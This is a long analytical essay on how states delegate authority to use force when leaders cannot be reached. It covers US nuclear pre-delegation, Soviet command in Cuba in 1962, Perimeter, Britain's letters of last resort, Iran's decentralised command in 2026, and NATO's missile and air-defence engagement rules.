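| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or from space | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through |
| Nuclear attack on the United States | The Soviet Union | Every effort |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" |

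Bundy traced the difference to Eisenhower's belief that using a nuclear weapon was much less serious if it would hit only military forces. The qualification in the last row is the weakest point, because a general losing a battle in Germany would decide for himself how long to keep trying to reach the White House. The ban on striking the Soviet Union was meant to keep such a battle from becoming a general nuclear war. It was stricter than the 1958 draft, which had let commanders attack some enemy forces inside Soviet territory. Burr doubts that Soviet leaders would have cooperated to keep a nuclear war limited.

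### Kennedy, Johnson and the locks

In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) recounts that Kennedy let the instructions stand and that they remained in force through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told colleagues that pre-delegation was not in the American interest. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He may have been thinking of the long-range missile that the US Air Force had test-fired in the middle of the Cuban crisis. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the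 updated instructions, and Johnson did.

At the briefing for that decision, Johnson and his advisers apparently misstated who was next in line after him. An aide's notes list the vice president and then McNamara, but the vice presidency was vacant in early 1964 and the Speaker of the House was legally next. That September, when the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater spoke about pre-delegation, Johnson said publicly that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him that this was inaccurate and suggested admitting that instructions existed for very specialised contingencies, but Johnson never corrected the statement.

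In October 1968, the Johnson administration changed the instructions for responding to an attack if the president died or disappeared. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reports from notes of the meeting on the change that the existing orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China. The orders applied even if the attack was small, accidental or conventional, and regardless of which country had launched it. The new instructions allowed a limited response against the country that had attacked, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous," and the Joint Chiefs agreed.

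Bundy's 1964 summary mentions neither China nor a nuclear response to a conventional attack on the United States, and Burr is unsure which war plan the 1968 notes refer to. But the notes suggest that much of the risk came from the plan the commander would have carried out. Eisenhower worked hard on who could act and when, but a commander who correctly concluded that the president was dead and the country under attack might still have had no option except to destroy two countries, one of which may have had no part in the attack.

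In its first years this system relied mainly on trust. An officer with a working weapon and a crew willing to obey him could use it, whatever his instructions. Permissive action links, electronic locks that disable a weapon until someone enters a code, were meant to prevent such unauthorized use. They were first intended to protect weapons in Europe, where members of Congress had seen American bombs loaded on allied aircraft and guarded by a single American sentry. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists Kennedy's memorandum on locks for NATO weapons from June 1962, a March 1963 decision to give the project the highest national priority, and an August 1963 paper on locks for the Minuteman missile.

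Coded locks protect nuclear weapons well against thieves, allies and junior officers, but much less against the few people who hold pre-delegated authority, because a commander who is expected to act if Washington is destroyed must already have the code. The locks were also adopted slowly. The US Navy kept them off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, arguing that a submarine might be unable to receive a code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the Minuteman code to a row of zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this.

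Blair's research also indicates that American pre-delegation lasted until at least the late 1980s. Whether any of it survives is still not public.

### Cuba, October 1962

While Eisenhower's instructions remained unchanged, Soviet leaders were deciding how much discretion to give General Issa Pliyev, who commanded about 42,000 troops in Cuba, 9,500 km from Moscow. Besides the medium-range missiles that American aircraft photographed, Pliyev had almost 100 tactical nuclear warheads for coastal cruise missiles, short-range Luna rockets and bombers. The US government greatly underestimated the number of troops and did not know that the tactical warheads had arrived.

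A Soviet General Staff draft order dated 8 September would have allowed Pliyev to use the Lunas on his own decision if he could not reach the defence ministry and American forces were landing or massing ships to land. Marshal Matvei Zakharov, chief of the General Staff and in 1941 the chief of staff in Odessa, signed it. The order also needed the signature of the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, to take effect, and he did not sign. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped to plan the deployment, said in the 1990s that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had already given Pliyev this power orally. Gribkov's memory is the main evidence for that claim, which some historians doubt.

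The later orders are better documented because the telegrams survive. On 22 October, with Kennedy about to speak on television, the leadership in Moscow discussed what orders to send Pliyev. That night Malinovsky ordered him to raise readiness and repel an invasion with all his forces except the nuclear ones. On 27 October another telegram categorically forbade him to use nuclear weapons of any kind without approval from Moscow, with no exception for lost communications.

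Moscow prepared to delegate when war seemed remote and took the discretion back as soon as war seemed close, the reverse of the pattern that worries Arceneaux. Khrushchev may simply have understood the stakes better once he had to imagine the weapons being used. But the prohibition depended on obedience, because Soviet tactical weapons of that time had no code locks, although a separate detachment guarded the warheads in storage. If American marines had landed and cut the link to Moscow, Pliyev would have had to choose between obeying his orders and using nuclear weapons to defend his army.

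Moscow had less control over the air defences. Pliyev's gunners were to fire only if the Americans attacked, and on 26 October he told Moscow that he would use his anti-aircraft weapons against an American air strike. The next morning a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft spent over an hour above Cuba and photographed Soviet positions. Officers who were there later said that General Stepan Grechko, the air-defence commander, tried to consult Pliyev, could not find him, and ordered a battery to fire after discussing it with another general. The missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The following day Malinovsky sent Pliyev a telegram mildly reproaching him for acting hastily when a settlement was in sight.

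The decision to shoot down the U-2 was a use of engagement authority, like the decisions on the *Vincennes* and at Oscarsborg, but it nearly led to a decision on using nuclear weapons. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier to bomb a missile site if the Soviets shot down a U-2. They thought Khrushchev had deliberately escalated the crisis, but he had neither ordered nor wanted the shootdown. Kennedy postponed the reprisal, partly because he suspected a mistake.

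That evening American destroyers forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. It was one of four diesel submarines that had sailed from the Arctic with one nuclear torpedo each. The ships' logs record the hunt and the small explosive charges that the destroyers dropped as signals. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but the submarine captains said it had never reached them. They had also been out of regular contact with their headquarters, and their compartments were so hot that men fainted.

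The rest of the account comes from participants' memories. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board the submarine, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with him, calmed him down. Other veterans doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. Arkhipov himself said in 1997 that the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with flares and gunfire and Savitsky took this for an attack. Some captains recalled an admiral telling them before they sailed that they could use the torpedo if the Americans holed their hull, while others said that only Moscow could authorise it. The story that three officers had to agree, and that Arkhipov cast the only vote against, is widely repeated but not well documented.

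Even on the most cautious reading of the evidence, a captain cut off from his headquarters controlled a nuclear weapon and did not know whether a war had started. No lock prevented him from firing it, and his superiors had left him unsure of his orders. Arkhipov was on board because he was chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and the other three boats carried no one in that position.

### Other answers to the loss of leaders

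The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system that would allow a nuclear launch even if its leadership had been destroyed. It went on duty in 1985. Most of what is public about it comes from Soviet officers and designers who spoke after the Cold War, notably Colonel Valery Yarynich. By their account, the leaders switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors then monitor for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while other equipment checks whether the communication lines to the General Staff still work. If the sensors detect explosions and the lines have failed, a few duty officers in a deep bunker gain the power to fire command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles.

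The designers of Perimeter, nicknamed "Dead Hand", considered a version that would retaliate by itself, but most accounts say that the leadership rejected it and kept the officers in the bunker. Yarynich thought Perimeter made the world safer, because a leader who trusted it could ignore a doubtful radar warning instead of launching at once. His argument has force, since several explosions on home soil are much harder to misread than a radar track. But it does not fully address McNamara's worry about an accident, and the officers would have had to decide with almost no information about who had attacked or why. Moscow also kept the system secret, so it could have done little to deter an American strike on the leadership.

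A new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine that carries ballistic missiles, and each boat keeps its letter in a safe. The commander may open it only after concluding that the British state has ceased to exist. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Former officials have described four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgment, or put the boat under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

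A prime minister's letter that tells the submarine commander to use his own judgment is the broadest form of pre-delegation. If the letter instead orders him to fire or to hold back, he has to decide only whether Britain has been destroyed, but the prime minister wrote the order without knowing who the enemy would be. Prime ministers also name deputies to decide in their place while a government still exists. British submarines need no code from shore to launch, so preventing an unauthorized launch depends on the several crew members who must act together.

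NATO's consultation rules do not delegate authority to use nuclear weapons. At Athens in 1962 the United States and Britain promised to consult the allies before using nuclear weapons, time and circumstances permitting. Since the late 1960s the alliance has had a Nuclear Planning Group, in which every ally except France takes part. NATO now says that a nuclear mission by the alliance needs the group's explicit approval as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Under the Athens formula, however, the allies might not be consulted if missiles were minutes away.

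Eisenhower's instructions made the position more awkward because NATO's supreme commander in Europe also headed the American European command. He answered to the allies in the first role and held a secret national authority in the second. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, predicted in 1958 that the instructions would leak and that allies might restrict American weapons or expel American forces. The instructions required commanders to follow any agreement with the country concerned. But Lay pointed out that the 1958 draft had replaced one requirement for a host country's consent with this vaguer wording, so that consent was needed only where an agreement required it. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) describes a Kennedy-era list of the governments that Washington had to consult, and of American deployments in countries that it believed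 it did not have to consult.

| Arrangement | Who receives power | Power received | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US instructions, from 1959 | A few senior commanders | Nuclear use against listed kinds of attack | A major attack, and no time or means to reach the president |
| Perimeter | Duty officers in a bunker | Sending the launch order | Activation by leaders, nuclear explosions, dead lines to the General Staff |
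| Letters of last resort | Each submarine commander | Whatever the letter provides | Checks show that the British state is gone |
| NATO consultation | Nobody | None | Allies consult, if time allows |

### Iran after the death of its leaders, 2026

No state has had to use any of these nuclear arrangements. The best recent evidence on how armed forces behave after losing their leaders comes from a conventional war, which the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day they killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the defence minister, the chief of staff of the armed forces and the head of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iran still fired missiles and drones across the region for weeks.

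The Guards had prepared for this since the 2000s. They called the scheme "mosaic defence" and gave each of Iran's 31 provinces its own headquarters and chain of command, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*. The scheme was originally meant to let a province resist a ground invasion after losing contact with Tehran. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) argues that it was still mostly a plan during the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025 and first took effect in 2026.

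Iran combined devolution with pre-delegation. A deputy defence minister said on television that each figure in the command structure had named successors reaching down three ranks, and Reuters reported that the Revolutionary Guards had delegated powers far down the ranks before the attack. Asked about attacks on Gulf states that had mediated for Iran, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera on 1 March that units were isolated and were acting on "general instructions" given in advance. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) prints a fuller quotation, in which he said that the attack on Oman "was not our choice" and that the forces had been told to be careful about their targets.

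Iranian officials had a motive to say this, because it gave them an excuse to offer angry neighbours. *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group hostile to the Iranian government, points out that Iran struck Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, which looks planned. The objection is fair but does not rule out delegation, because commanders working from target lists issued before the war would also have struck several countries at once. The evidence does not show which attacks the leaders had approved beforehand and which local commanders chose. Robert Tollast, an analyst quoted in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026), thought that local commanders knew what to do without orders but still needed some way to communicate, perhaps field telephones or messengers.

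The effect on restraint is easier to see. On Friday 6 March a three-man council standing in for the supreme leader agreed to stop attacks on neighbouring states unless their territory was used to attack Iran. President Masoud Pezeshkian announced the decision the next day and apologised. MIA's *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries* (2026) reported that he blamed the earlier strikes on forces that were left leaderless and had to act on their own. The National's *Iran's president says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* (2026) counted dozens of attacks after the decision, including three attempts on a Saudi oilfield that Saturday morning. The Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) reported that the Guards had answered only to Khamenei. An American commander's nuclear authority was to lapse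 once he could reach the president or a lawful successor. A similar clause would have helped little in Iran, where it was unclear whether the Guards accepted the council as a successor.

Missiles and drones also kept hitting Gulf states after a ceasefire took effect in April. In *An Already Tenuous Ceasefire in Iran Hovers on the Verge of Collapse* (2026), The Soufan Center could not tell whether the cause was decentralised command or Guards who disagreed with the agreement. A simpler explanation for some of the firing is that neither side had announced when the ceasefire would begin, as Euronews reported in *Iranian attacks continue in the Gulf, raising questions about ceasefire* (2026).

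Later disputes had less to do with junior officers. On 17 April Araghchi declared the Strait of Hormuz completely open to commercial ships. The next day the Guards' navy attacked several of them and closed the strait to all traffic, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* (2026). The navy announced the closure publicly in its own name, so this was a dispute among senior leaders over who had the authority to decide. At the end of April, Reuters' *Iran's Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader's Role* (2026) found that Iran no longer had a single undisputed arbiter, and that this might be hardening its position on talks. Ahmad Vahidi had led the Guards since the first days of the war, but Iran did not formally confirm him as their commander until August, according to Vatanka's *Iran's New War Cabinet Is Really an Old One* (2026).

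## Allied consent in minutes: NATO missile and air defence

On 4 March 2026, the fifth day of the war with Iran, a ballistic missile crossed Iraq and Syria towards Türkiye, and an interceptor fired from the eastern Mediterranean destroyed it. Türkiye belongs to NATO, whose 32 governments decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Their ambassadors met the next day to discuss the attack.

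### The consensus rule

Leo Michel notes in a 2024 memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) that NATO's founding treaty clearly requires unanimity only for inviting new members. Custom governs the allies' other decisions. The North Atlantic Council (NAC), NATO's highest political body, holds no formal votes. When ambassadors cannot state their governments' positions at the table, the Secretary General may circulate a written proposal, which passes if nobody objects in writing by a set deadline. A single objection normally sends the proposal back to a committee, and the Secretary General cannot overrule the objection.

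This "silence procedure" lets a government accept something it could not have voted for. In 1999, polls showed that 95 percent of Greeks opposed NATO's intervention in Kosovo, but the Greek government did not object and the air campaign went ahead. Greece was then able to stay out of the combat missions because joining a consensus does not oblige a state to take part.

Within 24 hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the allies invoked Article 5, the treaty's collective defence clause, for the first time. It helped that this committed them to little, since Article 5 lets each ally choose what assistance to give. The NAC did not agree on practical help until 4 October, when it approved eight measures that the United States had requested, including sending NATO radar aircraft to patrol American airspace.

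In early 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Türkiye feared an Iraqi attack and asked the NAC to have NATO's military staff plan its defence. France, Germany and Belgium, which opposed the coming war, objected. The stand-off lasted several days, until Germany and Belgium agreed to move the request to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat. The committee quickly approved the plans and sent air defences to Türkiye.

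The same 19 governments applied the same rule in both years, deciding quickly when they agreed and slowly when they did not. This fits Michel's view that the rule is usually blamed for political disagreements. Some American senators wanted to abolish the rule after the 2003 dispute, but Colin Powell, the secretary of state, answered that no ally, "including the United States", would let others decide its defence commitments. The allies can no longer bypass France by using the Defence Planning Committee, which they dissolved in 2010, a year after France rejoined NATO's military structures. An ally that objected today would have to change its mind in the NAC itself.

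Michel expected NATO to reduce such delays by giving more authority to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the American general who commands its operations. In a footnote he suggests that SACEUR might move forces or raise their readiness himself (readiness authority), while the NAC would still decide whether to use them (engagement authority). This arrangement would have met most of Türkiye's needs in 2003, because no attack had begun. Defending against a missile already in flight also requires someone to have the authority to fire.

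### Frühling and Sinjen's proposals

When Frühling and Sinjen published their paper in August 2010, NATO was developing missile defences mainly to protect deployed troops. According to the NATO Defense College's summary of the paper, President Barack Obama had changed the design of a larger shield planned by the United States but remained committed to defending allied territory. Many people thought he had all but ended the plans for that shield.

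The paper treated the defence of territory and population as an essential mission. It advised the allies to expand their existing missile defence programme to provide the command and control network, linking sensors, headquarters and weapons, for defending the whole continent. It also recommended that European members set up a common fund to buy a limited number of SM-3s, American interceptors that hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, and assign them to NATO vessels. The alliance, it added, should keep reviewing the threat and the technology and adapt its defences to both.

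The College thought missile defence was likely to be a major obstacle to agreement on NATO's new strategy that autumn. In November, however, the allies agreed at Lisbon to develop a missile defence for their European territory and population. They also built a command network, centred at Ramstein in Germany. NATO's *Ballistic missile defence* explains that all members pay for this network, while individual states contribute the interceptors and sensors. The United States provides the largest share, with launch sites in Romania and Poland, a radar at Kürecik in eastern Türkiye, and destroyers based at Rota in Spain.

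NATO therefore has a common system for deciding which weapon could stop a missile, but each weapon belongs to one member and its crew answers to that member's government. Because the interceptors are national, the allies could leave the rules for firing them open, at least in public. If they had owned the interceptors jointly, they would have had to agree on those rules before the first one went to sea.

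Alexander Bitter, a German officer, had raised the question three years earlier in *NATO and Missile Defence* (2007). He observed that an attacking missile would pass over many countries in a very short time. He argued that if the Europeans chose to rely on American defences, Germany and its partners would need some influence over the decisions, and he proposed a Missile Defence Planning Group within the alliance.

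His concern is usually a reason to keep control in national capitals, but here it supports pre-delegation. No German minister could influence an American ship's captain during the few minutes of a missile's flight, so Germany could do so only by helping to write his instructions beforehand. If a government insists on giving its consent at the time, the captain will probably either fire without it or not fire at all.

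### A time budget for one missile

American infrared satellites detect a launch first. In a 2012 article, the US Air Force's space command reported that NATO was receiving the satellites' data as quickly and accurately as American forces did. Radars then have to track the missile long enough to predict where it will land. Staff at Ramstein match the missile to a ship or battery that can reach it, and someone decides whether to fire.

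The distance to the target determines how long all this can take. A missile launched at 45 degrees that lands a distance R away over flat ground stays in the air for about √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). An analyst quoted in Turkish Minute's *NATO says it intercepted last week's Iran-fired missile headed for Turkey* suggested that the March missiles came from a base at Damghan in northern Iran. Damghan is about 1,700 km from Incirlik, an air base in southern Türkiye, so the formula gives 589 seconds. The curvature of the earth and the slower climb under power add about a minute, for a total of roughly 650 seconds.

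London is about 4,400 km from Tehran, and the same calculation, corrected for curvature, gives 19 minutes. The headline of RUSI's *The United Kingdom* (2026), a notice of comments in the newspaper la Repubblica, gives 20. Most prewar estimates put the range of Iran's missiles at about 2,000 km, but RUSI's expert thought Iran might have adapted a space rocket to fire at Diego Garcia, a more distant island base in the Indian Ocean.

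The table breaks down the time of both flights, in seconds. The last 40 seconds are roughly the time the missile spends below 100 km, where an SM-3 can no longer hit it. The times for detection, tracking, passing the order and the interceptor's flight are assumptions, and the British column applies only if a suitable ship is in position.

| Step | Iran to southern Türkiye | Iran to Britain |
|---|---|---|
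| A satellite detects the launch and reports it | 60 | 60 |
| Radar tracks the missile and predicts its target | 120 | 120 |
| Time left for the decision | 190 | 740 |
| The order reaches the ship and the interceptor leaves | 60 | 60 |
| The interceptor flies to the missile | 180 | 180 |
| The missile falls through the atmosphere | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 650 | 1,200 |

On these figures, an interceptor defending Türkiye must be launched within 430 seconds of the missile's takeoff, or a little over seven minutes, and only about three of those minutes are available for the decision. Consulting the 32 allies one after another would allow six seconds for each. If the commander also wants time to see whether the first interceptor misses before firing another, the first must be launched at least 180 seconds sooner, which leaves at most ten seconds to decide. A missile aimed at Britain would leave about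 12 minutes, which is enough to telephone a prime minister but hardly enough to assemble the NAC.

NATO has published only one time for the interception on 4 March. Colonel Martin O'Donnell, spokesman for SACEUR's headquarters, said that detecting, tracking and destroying the missile took less than ten minutes in total. Any successful interception on that route would have to be about that fast, because the missile would otherwise have landed. The total does not show how much of the time was spent on a decision, or whether anyone made one beyond checking that the missile met conditions agreed in advance.

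Hypersonic weapons would leave even less time. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson (2025), in *An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat*, explain that these weapons reduce the time available for detection and can change course in flight, so a crew may have only seconds to engage them. The changes of course also make it harder to predict the target. Waiting might therefore allow a better-informed decision, but there would be no time to wait.

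### What the allies have to settle beforehand

Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson also warn that NATO can't defend everywhere, which is awkward for an alliance whose stated aim is to protect all its European population and territory. If two missiles approach and the ship in range can stop only one, someone must already have decided whether an air base matters more than a city, when both are in NATO countries. The allies would struggle to agree on this in peacetime, and they could not begin discussing it after a launch.

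NATO also needs a rule for missiles near the edge of the area it defends. The missile of 4 March was apparently heading for Incirlik, where the United States keeps a large air force presence. But The Daily Beast reported that a Turkish official told Agence France-Presse that Iran had probably aimed it at Cyprus and that it had strayed. Iran denied firing at Türkiye. Because Cyprus is not a NATO member, a crew that fires only to protect allied territory would have to hold fire until the predicted impact point moved into allied territory, and by then a good chance to intercept might have passed.

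Interceptors are scarce, so commanders need to know when they may let a missile fall. The decision is easy when the missile will land in the sea, but harder when a conventional warhead will probably land on farmland, especially for the ally whose territory it would hit. The destroyers at Rota have several roles and serve the NATO mission only "when required", so allies also need to know whether an American commander may keep some interceptors back for his own forces.

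A successful interception can cause damage too. Debris fell near Dörtyol in southern Türkiye on 4 March, hurting nobody, and local reports suggested that it came from the interceptor. Bitter noted that NATO was already studying falling debris in 2007, along with nuclear explosions at high altitude, which can damage electronics over a wide area. To protect Germany, NATO might have to shoot down a missile over Romania. The Romanian government would be accepting a risk to its own people from the debris, and the interceptor might also have to cross Romanian airspace. The government can agree to both in advance, perhaps with limits, but there would be no time to ask it during an attack.

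NATO's air and missile defence policy, which its defence ministers endorsed in February 2025, describes a system that operates at all hours and to which members have permanently assigned "national authority to defend Allies" (NATO 2025). The policy places the system under SACEUR. Headquarters set the direction and distribute resources, while lower levels respond flexibly to events. The policy does not specify who gives the final order to fire. It could be a sergeant at a console, a captain at sea or a general at Ramstein, and NATO understandably does not publish the detailed rules.

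### March 2026

The commander of NATO's Air Command raised the alliance-wide missile defence posture on the day of the interception and recommended keeping it there until the threat from Iran subsided. SACEUR agreed. The ambassadors discussed the decision on 5 March and gave it "strong and unanimous support", according to O'Donnell's statement in Joint Forces News' *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (2026). NATO's missile defence page, updated on 6 March, instead says that SACEUR ordered the increase. In both versions an officer acted before the ambassadors met, but if the first is right, the authority to do so extended at least one level below SACEUR.

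In its account of the ambassadors' meeting, NATO (2026) said that SACEUR would keep adjusting the posture "whenever needed". The allies evidently treated this as his decision.

It is much less clear who held authority for the shot. Turkish Minute (2026) reported that a US military source had told the journalist Michael Weiss that an American ship fired an SM-3, but the Pentagon would not name the vessel. Defence Industry Europe's *NATO intercepts Iranian ballistic missile headed for Turkey* lists six American destroyers in the area, two of them assigned to Europe's missile defences.

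The order could have reached such a ship through NATO's centre at Ramstein or from American commanders acting for the United States alone. At a 2022 event recorded in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Missile Defense of NATO and Partners in Europe* (2022), a speaker described an American task force in Naples that ran all the maritime missile defences and supported the Ramstein centre. But the United States was at war with Iran, and a captain would hardly have needed NATO's permission to protect American airmen at Incirlik. SACEUR also commands US forces in Europe, so both chains lead to the same general.

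NATO's policy of permanently assigned authority makes the first explanation plausible, but the public statements do not identify who gave the order or in what capacity. The interception is therefore weak evidence that allies will let a NATO officer fire under authority delegated in advance. It might only show that the country with the interceptors can act alone. The evidence on readiness is better, because the officers who raised the posture acted in NATO's name and for the whole alliance.

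Orders under the two kinds of command could also conflict. Suppose another missile were heading for a Turkish town and Washington had told an American captain to save his last interceptors for a carrier. He might be expected to fire under NATO's rules but would have to hold fire under his national orders. In March the interests of Türkiye and the United States coincided, so the question of which instruction would prevail did not arise.

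This case was favourable in other ways too. No airliner leaves the atmosphere or descends at several kilometres a second, so there was little danger of killing passengers by mistake. The interceptor could not hit Iranian soil, and shooting the missile down did not oblige the allies to enter the war. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, played down the idea that the attack might trigger Article 5.

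In both 2003 and 2026, Türkiye needed protection from a neighbour during an American war in the region. In 2003, worry among allies that disliked the war about being drawn in held up even the planning of Turkish defences. An ally could have had the same worry in 2026, but SACEUR had already raised the posture by the time the ambassadors met. The consensus rule might have delayed that decision if allies had needed to approve it first. Instead, the rule made the decision harder to reverse, because an ally that wanted to lower the posture would presumably have had to persuade the others to overrule SACEUR.

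NATO forces intercepted three more missiles on 9, 13 and 30 March, according to Daily Sabah's *NATO reaffirms readiness after Iran strike toward Türkiye* (2026). After the second attack, Türkiye announced that a Patriot air-defence battery was being prepared in Malatya province, where the Kürecik radar stands. Because the posture was already raised, commanders could prepare for the later missiles without restarting the political discussion.

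### Drones and fighters on the eastern flank

Drones and aircraft are harder to deal with because their purpose is often unclear. On 10 September 2025, allied forces shot down Russian drones over Poland. Just over a week later, Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace before NATO jets escorted them out, and neither side fired. Estonia's foreign minister later said his country had sought different rules ever since.

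Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chair of NATO's Military Committee, told Defense One (2025) that the rules for firing varied greatly depending on the threat, for example whether the drones or jets were known to be armed. The decision might fall to the pilot or go up to SACEUR. Some countries also needed political approval before their forces could fire. Poland announced that it would shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission.

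A requirement to seek political approval is one form of national caveat, a restriction that a state places on how an allied commander may use its forces. Allies argued constantly about caveats in Afghanistan, where some governments limited what their troops could do and others complained that their own soldiers were taking more of the risk. Michel thinks the consensus rule may have encouraged caveats, since a government could approve an operation and then restrict its own part in it. Governments imposed fewer caveats after NATO commanders pressed them publicly and privately.

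Caveats matter more in the Baltic states than in Poland. Poland has its own fighters and can order them to fire, but Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have none. Since 2004 other allies have taken turns guarding their airspace under the Baltic Air Policing mission, which now has more than a dozen jets at two airfields. These jets normally met Russian aircraft over international waters, identified them and escorted them. In the mid-2010s the chief of staff of NATO's Air Command told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the jets could not engage another aircraft unless they first returned to national command. Under that rule, a Baltic government facing an intruder would depend on the government that had lent the jet to decide whether to engage.

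The mission first opened fire in 2026. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia, and on 8 June a French Rafale shot down another over Latvia. Both were probably Ukrainian drones that had gone off course. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* reports that, according to the Latvian defence minister, NATO's command made the decision to shoot down the second drone. If so, authority had begun to shift before the allies formally changed the mission.

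### The Ankara decision

At their summit in Ankara in July 2026, the allies agreed to turn air policing into an air defence mission. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said that pilots would have a wider mandate, including destroying "objects that pose a threat", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *NATO upgrades Baltic Air Policing mission to air defence*. He said that the older mission suited peacetime, when escorting an intruder showed that the allies had noticed it, and that conditions were no longer entirely peaceful.

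The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), also drawing on Reuters, adds that Nausėda spoke of wider powers for SACEUR. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany would decide whether to intercept or destroy a target. He told the Estonian broadcaster ERR, in an interview relayed by Radio Tavisupleba, RFE/RL's Georgian service, that the command centre first finds the object, for example by radar, and the pilot then identifies it by eye. Once it is clear that the shot will not cause harm on the ground, he said, the pilot can fire without anyone having to call a capital.

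This is close to pre-delegation in the strict sense, though the pilot's discretion seems narrower than some headlines implied, because in Pevkur's account the centre issues the instruction. It is not public how far a pilot may act without instruction from Uedem, for example after losing radio contact.

Lithuania's defence ministry confirmed that NATO had switched from Baltic air policing to air defence in August, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). In mid-September Italian jets shot down a drone, probably Russian, over the Kaišiadorys district in central Lithuania, the first such shoot-down over the country. NATO has also titled its general page on the subject "NATO Air Defence".

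The Lithuanian ministry described the main change differently from the ministers in Ankara. In a statement quoted in tv3.lt's *NATO stiprina oro gynybą Baltijos šalyse* ("NATO strengthens air defence in the Baltic states"), it stressed that commanders could now concentrate air defences more quickly where they were most needed. The system covers ground-based missiles and sensors as well as fighters. Moving them uses readiness authority and should cause few objections, except perhaps from the ally that loses them. The transfer of engagement authority matters more, but the public evidence for it comes mostly from what Baltic politicians said they had obtained.

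Caveats may also survive. Großwald notes that nations can still attach them to their own jets, and Pevkur made the same exception. With up to three allies on duty at a time, commanders at Uedem may find that the nearest pilot needs approval from his capital while another, ten minutes away, does not. If the only jets on alert in Lithuania come from a country with a strict caveat, their pilots will again need approval by telephone from their capital until that country's rotation ends.

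### Saving a few minutes over Lithuania

The argument for the new arrangement is that time is short, even though drones are much slower than missiles. A propeller drone flying at 180 km/h takes more than 25 minutes to cover the roughly 80 km from the Belarusian border to Kaišiadorys. If the jets take 15 minutes to get into the air and another five to find the drone, the pilot has about seven minutes left, which is enough time to reach a minister, at least during office hours.

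But the pilot also needs somewhere safe for the drone to fall. At that speed it covers 3 km a minute, so it may cross a stretch of forest with no houses in only a minute or two. If permission arrives after that, the pilot has to wait for another empty area, and the drone may reach a town first. A cruise missile at 900 km/h would cross the same 80 km in a little over five minutes, before jets on the ground could intercept it. Pre-delegation would help against such a missile only if fighters were already in the air or a ground battery could fire.

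A single commander also removes the need to coordinate two or three governments. Under the old rules, a Romanian pilot following a drone from Estonia into Latvia might have needed to know what all three governments wanted. The centre at Uedem can apply one set of conditions on both sides of the border, and it has a larger air picture than any Baltic state alone. This reduces one danger of delegating authority downwards, because the people who receive it have more information than the capitals do.

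The danger is that they fire at the wrong thing. That mistake does fairly little harm when the target is a drone, because a drone has no crew. The Ukrainian drones that strayed into Estonia and Latvia could also have killed people on the ground, whoever had launched them. Lithuania has accused Russia of deliberately diverting such drones towards the Baltic states. If this is true, a pilot might misjudge who was responsible for a drone and still be right to destroy it.

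Shooting down a crewed aircraft is a different decision from shooting down a drone. According to RFE/RL, the new mandate covers military aircraft that enter Baltic airspace and threaten security. The Russian fighters that violated Estonian airspace in September 2025 stayed for 12 minutes and did not attack anything. Shooting one down would have killed a Russian pilot and might have started a wider fight, in which every ally would have had to decide what Article 5 required. The allies could reasonably let Uedem decide about drones but leave decisions about Russian fighters to SACEUR or the politicians, unless a fighter was about to attack. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the allies have made this distinction.

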